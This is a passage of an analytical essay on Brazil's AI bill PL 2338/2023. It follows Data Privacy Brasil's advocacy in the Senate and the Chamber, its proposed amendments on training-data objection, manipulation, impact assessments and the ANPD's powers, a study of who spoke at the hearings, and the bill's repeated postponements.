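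That limit is reasonable for a film recommendation, but it depends on a good high-risk list. Because credit scoring is not on the list, the woman refused a loan would lose the rights to an explanation and human review that Pacheco's bill gave her, and would have to rely on the data protection law instead. FIEMG acknowledges that systems outside the high-risk category can affect people significantly, and gives no figure for the cost of reviewing those systems' decisions.

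CNI's position also seems to have softened. On 5 December Gomes thanked CNI for indicating "convergence" with his text, after he had cut most of the worker protections it opposed.

### The reply from Bioni, Mendes and Almeida

In July 2025, Bioni answered the industry's main argument in a newspaper article, *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*. He wrote it with Laura Schertel Mendes, the Commission of Jurists' rapporteur, and Virgilio Almeida, a former head of information technology policy at Brazil's science ministry. They rejected the idea that "to regulate is to kill innovation" and argued that clear rules give companies legal certainty and, combined with public investment, encourage responsible innovation.

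They also denied that the bill copied the EU's AI Act, arguing that the Brazilian bill is less prescriptive, relies on existing regulators, and bases its requirements on how a system is used. An AI system that controls irrigation on a farm would not need an impact assessment, but one that decides who receives welfare would have to meet stricter requirements.

Their main example of innovation under regulation is Pix, Brazil's popular instant payment system, which the central bank developed with financial institutions. Pix shows that a regulator can help create a successful technology, but it is weaker evidence about this bill, because a central bank building a payment network is very different from a start-up having to assess its own product. Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won’t Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil* adds that the consumer code and the data protection law did not harm the market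 economy, and that heavily regulated sectors such as aviation and healthcare innovate a lot. These examples count against the claim that regulation always kills innovation, but they do not show whether those sectors would have innovated more, or less safely, under lighter rules.

In the same article, Data Privacy Brasil described asking ChatGPT to play a lobbyist opposed to any AI law. The chatbot produced the familiar arguments, including that regulation kills innovation. The exercise is effective satire of lobbyists, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

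There is also evidence against the claim that Brazil's bill is lighter than the European law. Laís Martins cites an analysis of the November 2024 text by the think tank ITS Rio, which counted 56 obligations. More than half applied equally to companies that provide, distribute and use AI systems, whereas most of the EU's duties fall on developers. Brazil's bill could still be shorter and more flexible, as Bioni and his co-authors argue, while placing duties on more companies.

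They also quote former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's warning that rigid rules may be making Europe less competitive. So they accept that badly designed regulation can hurt innovation, which is a more plausible position than either side's slogans. How much this particular bill would cost and how much harm it would prevent are still in dispute. Neither their article nor the industry letter includes an estimate of either.

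### Supporting a weakened text

On 3 December, two days before the committee vote, Data Privacy Brasil announced its support for Gomes's report. It acknowledged setbacks for workers, to whom the Constitution promises protection from automation, but concluded that the text sought a balance between innovation and rights. The press office issued the statement, and Bioni did not sign it. When Gomes presented the report on 28 November, he had thanked Bioni by name among the members of the Commission of Jurists who had helped the Senate.

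The coalition had published its own statement on 29 November. The title called for regulation that protects rights and warned of "setbacks" and "threats" in the bill, alongside its guarantees. Data Privacy Brasil linked to the coalition's statement in its own and presented the two as parts of the same campaign. Data Privacy Brasil's statement opened more warmly, by endorsing the rapporteur's text.

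Other members of the coalition also gave the bill qualified support. Fernandes called its controls "partially sufficient". After the Senate vote, Paula Guedes told Brasil de Fato that the text secured the minimum and that the Chamber should consider further changes. Gomes had already listed the coalition among the organisations that supported his work, along with the São Paulo industry federation (Fiesp) and the banking federation (Febraban).

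The coalition had good reasons to accept the compromise. The Senate had already extended the committee five times, and little suggested that another delay would produce a stronger bill. Valente and Helena Martins reported that the federal government, previously a quiet ally, had begun to favour a weaker text after its economic and industry ministries joined the talks. Gomes's report kept the bans, the impact assessments and the open high-risk list, and approving it would shelve PL 21/2020, which the coalition had opposed for years.

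The case for refusing to endorse the text was that public support gave away bargaining power. Data Privacy Brasil endorsed it while asking the Senate not to weaken it further, and two days later Gomes removed the rule on recommendation algorithms anyway. The organization could have made its support conditional on that rule and on human review for workers. The threat might not have achieved much, since the campaigners had no votes in the committee and the opposition did, but they had little to lose by trying.

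Supporting the bill was probably right, because the realistic alternative was a weaker law or none. But the statement was too generous, because it mentioned the losses for workers and left out the voluntary preliminary assessment, which affects every sector. After the vote, Data Privacy Brasil told Laís Martins that the legislation "remains protective of fundamental rights", although by then one of the three threats it had warned about had come true.

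Workers lost the most in the compromise. SEESP, the São Paulo engineers' union, judged in its *Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023* that the bill still did not fully guarantee labour rights. Only the deputies can now restore the missing protections.

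## Working on the Chamber of Deputies since 2025

Data Privacy Brasil had ended up defending the bill in the Senate, but in the Chamber it tried to restore some of what the Senate had removed and to add new rights. Its main tool was *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), which it wrote in September for the aides of the special committee's members. For each article it wants to change, the organisation gives the Senate's wording, its reasons, and its own wording in red, which an aide could copy straight into an amendment.

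The document is the research team's collective work and names Bioni only as one of the organisation's three directors.

Data Privacy Brasil's paper offers little to the people who lost most in the Senate. None of its seven chapters is about workers, and the chapter on risk contains no proposal to put credit scoring or recommendation algorithms back on the high-risk list. The organization may have left those issues to the coalition, which in August 2025 sent deputies short papers on risk classification and people's rights, and asked for meetings.

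### The right to object to AI training

Article 5 of the Senate text gives anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, the right to information about their interactions with AI, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Data Privacy Brasil would add the right to object to the use of personal data in building databases and training AI systems.

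Its reason is that companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta updated their terms of use and began training AI on their users' data by default. They relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in Brazil's data protection law for using personal data without consent. The law already gives people a right to object, but only to processing that breaks the law, and Data Privacy Brasil finds that this right has little effect in practice. The ANPD calls the right essential in its guidance, but Data Privacy Brasil argues that the authority has not been able to cope with several companies doing this at once.

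Suppose a woman has posted family photos on a platform for ten years, and the platform announces that it will train an image generator on them. Under the current law, she may have to show that the platform is acting illegally before she can stop it. Under the new right, she could refuse without having to show this.

The proposal sets no deadline for the company's answer and does not cover what happens if a model has already been trained on the photos. Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult and can require retraining it. The right is also an opt-out, so a company could still use the data of everyone who missed the change in its terms. And because Article 5 protects people "affected" by an AI system, a developer could argue that someone whose old blog posts it copied is not affected. Regulation could settle most of these points, but the last requires amending Article 5.

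Another bill, PL 6706/25, concerns the same problem. According to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a version that applies data protection rules to the data AI systems use. That would confirm that the existing rules apply, but would not by itself strengthen the existing right to object.

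### Manipulation and fake content

Data Privacy Brasil also proposes a right not to suffer "abusive" manipulation by AI that harms a person's autonomy. It worries about chatbots that flatter their users or pass for human company, and about heavy use that may worsen delusions in people with some mental health conditions. It expects that this right would make developers design chatbots that seem less human, although the proposed wording does not mention design.

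The new right would apply whatever the developer intended. This would partly make up for the coalition's failure in the Senate to remove the references to purpose from the bill's prohibitions. But a court would have to decide when flattery becomes abusive, and the proposal gives it no criteria.

Data Privacy Brasil warns that AI-generated images and videos can manipulate public opinion and damage trust in democratic institutions. But the labelling duty it proposes covers only commercial and advertising content, so it would not apply to a fake video of a candidate.

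### Impact assessments

Data Privacy Brasil's most important proposal on assessments would require companies to do a preliminary assessment of their systems' risk. Under Article 12 of the Senate text, a company "may" (*poderá*) do one. The proposal would change this to "must" (*deverá*), as in Pacheco's bill.

It argues that the preliminary assessment saves companies trouble by showing them whether they need to do a full one. That is a good argument for companies unsure of their duties, but the bigger benefit is probably that companies that would rather not know can no longer use ignorance as an excuse for skipping the full assessment.

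Data Privacy Brasil wants the law to require the same four stages for the full assessment as Pacheco's bill did. The Senate had replaced them with a shorter list of things to record and left the details to regulators. Data Privacy Brasil complains that the "first version" of the bill lacked an adequate method, which is wrong if it means Pacheco's bill.

The document also contains a drafting mistake. Another new article, 25-C, sets out a "simplified procedure" without limiting it to any group of systems. Read literally, it applies to all of them, so a company could use it to avoid the longer list of requirements in Article 25-B. A few extra words would fix this, but the document's main appeal is that its wording is ready to use.

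The last change concerns public participation in assessments. The Senate text lets regulators decide when it is needed. Data Privacy Brasil would require it every time unless the ANPD, working with the sector's regulator, allowed an exception. People affected by a high-risk system could take part themselves or through a civil-society organisation. A city that wanted to use an AI system to flag welfare fraud would have to hear from claimants first, while it could still change the system.

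The proposal would give groups like Data Privacy Brasil a formal role in companies' assessments. It does not specify who decides whether a group represents the people affected, so a company could pick a friendly one.

### The ANPD's powers

Under the Senate text, the ANPD writes general rules, while the regulators of health, banking and other sectors decide which uses in their own fields are high-risk. Data Privacy Brasil expects this to produce contradictory rules. It would put the ANPD clearly in charge:

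- Sector regulators could issue their own AI rules only after the ANPD had set general ones, and would have to follow them.
- The ANPD could review a sector regulator's high-risk classifications.
- It would have priority in opening investigations, and could invite sector regulators to join.
- It would have the final say within the administration on how to interpret the law.

The review power could help the woman whose bank refused her a loan. If the banking regulator decided that credit scoring was not high-risk, the ANPD might overrule it and restore her rights to an explanation and human review. But the proposed wording refers to reviewing the classification of systems "as high-risk", and a bank could argue that this does not cover a decision to leave a system off the list.

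Data Privacy Brasil argues that the ANPD should write its general rules before other regulators act, because companies would otherwise face the rules at different times, depending on how fast their own regulator worked. But if the ANPD took two years, a health regulator that was ready after six months would have to wait another eighteen. A deadline for the ANPD would reduce this problem, but the proposal only requires it to prioritize the rules on impact assessments.

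The proposal also keeps the Senate's wording that gives sector regulators the "prevailing" role on technical matters in their markets. Together with the ANPD's new power of review, this wording would preserve some of the conflict that Data Privacy Brasil wants to remove.

Bioni's organisation is asking for more power for the ANPD, and he sits on the council that advises it. The argument for consistent rules does not depend on that connection, but deputies should know about it.

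### Data interoperability and the work with IDP

Interoperability means that different systems and organisations can exchange data and use it. Data Privacy Brasil developed its proposals on this with IDP, the university where Bioni teaches. Laura Schertel Mendes, the Commission of Jurists' rapporteur, directs a research centre on law and the internet there. *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Mendes, 2025) sets out the joint proposals. Mendes wrote it with five co-authors, including Bioni, who is not named as an author on the longer document of the same title.

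The joint text would require AI systems and other digital services on the Brazilian market to be interoperable by design. Providers would have to offer open programming interfaces and use machine-readable formats. They could not use closed technology to lock in customers, except for reasons of cybersecurity or public interest. A hospital, for example, could then change the supplier of its diagnostic software without losing access to years of records. Mendes and her co-authors hope this will increase competition and innovation.

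The idea is sensible, but this may be the wrong bill for it. The duty would cover digital services unrelated to AI, and the authors write that interoperability needs its own specific laws. Adding it here would give business groups another reason to call the bill too broad. Data Privacy Brasil is more cautious in its longer document, which makes interoperability one feature of a voluntary governance programme for companies and lets sector regulators set standards.

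Easier sharing also means more organisations may hold a person's data. Both sets of proposals require sharing to respect fundamental rights, but someone who objected to AI training would still need a way to make that objection apply at each company that receives the data.

### Who spoke at the hearings

The Chamber's committee held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, which Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, analyses the eleven that had outside speakers. The researchers followed the hearings, summarised what each person said and, from July, checked their notes against the official records. They sorted the speakers into four sectors by the affiliation given on the official list. They counted an idea as an emerging theme only if it was absent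 from the Senate's final report or had been little discussed in Congress before.

The published shares are averages of the percentages for each hearing, and they add up to only 97.4%. The figure for academia seems to be a mistake, since the same method gives about 17.6%. Converting the percentages back to numbers of people gives 72 speakers and similar shares.

| Sector | Published share | Speakers | Share of all speakers |
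|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% | 24 | 33.3% |
| Government | 27.7% | 21 | 29.2% |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14 | 19.4% |
| Academia | 15.0% | 13 | 18.1% |

Even the civil-society figure overstates how often deputies heard from groups like the coalition's members. Six of the fourteen civil-society speakers, including representatives of record companies and book publishers, appeared at the two copyright hearings. Another spoke for Conexis, the telecoms operators' association, although the study's own list of participants puts it in the private sector. Four hearings had no civil-society speaker, including all three on competitiveness and infrastructure. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the line between business and civil society is blurred, and they did not examine whom each group really represents.

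Bioni and Mendes addressed the committee on 10 June, at its first hearing with outside guests. Virgilio Almeida, who wrote the July 2025 newspaper article with them, spoke in September. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business also sent speakers. In the Senate, the big technology companies had mostly let others argue for them.

Copyright was one of the most fiercely disputed issues. Cultural groups and publishers wanted to keep the Senate's chapter, which would make companies pay for the works they use in training. Most technology companies said that licensing everything in advance was impractical. They preferred to let owners opt out electronically, and to tie payment to what the systems produce or to collective schemes. The chapter was the campaigners' clearest success in the Senate, and this dispute has put it at risk again.

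Speakers also disagreed about whether Brazil needs a new AI regulator. Some feared that the job would overload existing bodies such as the ANPD, whose role the organisation wants to expand. Newer ideas included public computing facilities for start-ups, ethics committees for AI in healthcare, and state-level AI policies like Piauí's.

The study by Rodrigues and colleagues is more useful for its record of who spoke than for its commentary. They state several times that it does not express Data Privacy Brasil's position, but in the conclusion Data Privacy Brasil "reiterates" that the law must follow the Constitution's principles of dignity and equality. They also warn against giving priority to corporate views, and write that there is no sign that balanced, democratic regulation harms innovation. Whether regulation harms innovation is the point in dispute, and they cite no research on it.

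### The unpublished text

Rodrigues and colleagues expected the committee's final report in December 2025. On 10 December the coalition published an open letter asking to see the rapporteur's unpublished text and for time to study it.

Data Privacy Brasil's proposals correct the Senate's wording, so they lose much of their value if Ribeiro is working on a different text. Changing "may" to "must" in Article 12 achieves nothing if he has deleted the article. He might also have accepted the change but exempted most companies from it in a later article. The campaigners could object to that exemption only after seeing it, and they might then have very little time. In the Senate, the committee voted a week after Gomes presented his November text.

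A rapporteur has some reason to keep a draft private during negotiations, because every group that dislikes a clause will attack it as soon as it is public, perhaps before he has found the votes for the whole text. This doesn't justify a quick vote once negotiations are over.

Secrecy also favours organisations that can afford to lobby in person. The legal scholar Yasmin Curzi has drawn attention to the cost of lobbying in Brasília. An organisation can email proposed amendments from anywhere, but it usually needs regular meetings with deputies and their staff to find out what is in an unpublished draft. Large companies and trade associations can afford this more easily than most members of the coalition.

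At a meeting of CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, on 23 January 2026, Bioni described Ribeiro as open to contributions and as preferring concrete wording. Bioni also raised the need for public scrutiny of risk at the meeting, which brought together government, business, civil society and scientists. His account supports Data Privacy Brasil's decision to write actual clauses. But Ribeiro could welcome suggestions without disclosing how he had used them, and six months later he still had not presented a report.

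### Postponements and the end of the legislature

In early June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber to approve the bill by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote, saying that the text was still being prepared and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). If Motta had kept to his timetable, the committee would have voted almost as soon as the public saw the text, as the coalition had feared in December.

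An agreement with the Senate makes sense because senators can reject any of the Chamber's changes. It could also limit what the campaigners can win back, since the Senate has already turned down several of their demands.

The federal government had meanwhile added a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, so the final rules may end up in two laws. On 17 June, Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on incentives for data centres and ruled out including those incentives in the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*).

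In July Congress put the AI bill off until after the elections. Ribeiro was still its rapporteur in late August, while campaigning, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, three days before the first round of voting, the bill was still in the Chamber.

On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December. Grandi (2026) reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* that the 2027 budget is one of the main priorities. The push may also unblock the regulation of big technology companies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026).

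Digital markets regulation has its own civil-society campaign. In November, 64 organisations backed a bill to limit big technology companies' market power and asked for stronger powers for Cade, the competition authority, according to Correio do Povo's *Organizações da sociedade civil defendem PL que limita o poder*. The communication-rights group DiraCom complains in *O Brasil precisa regular as Big Techs* that repeated changes, amid lobbying by the companies, threaten to strip the digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, of its substance. Data Privacy Brasil made much the same complaint about the AI bill in 2024. The two campaigns are now competing for deputies' time in the same few weeks.

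The newly elected Chamber takes office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill that came from the Senate remains pending when the legislature changes, but a special committee is dissolved. If the current committee has not voted by then, the new Chamber will have to choose another route for the bill and perhaps another rapporteur. Data Privacy Brasil could resubmit the same proposals, but many of the deputies reading them would not have attended the hearings.
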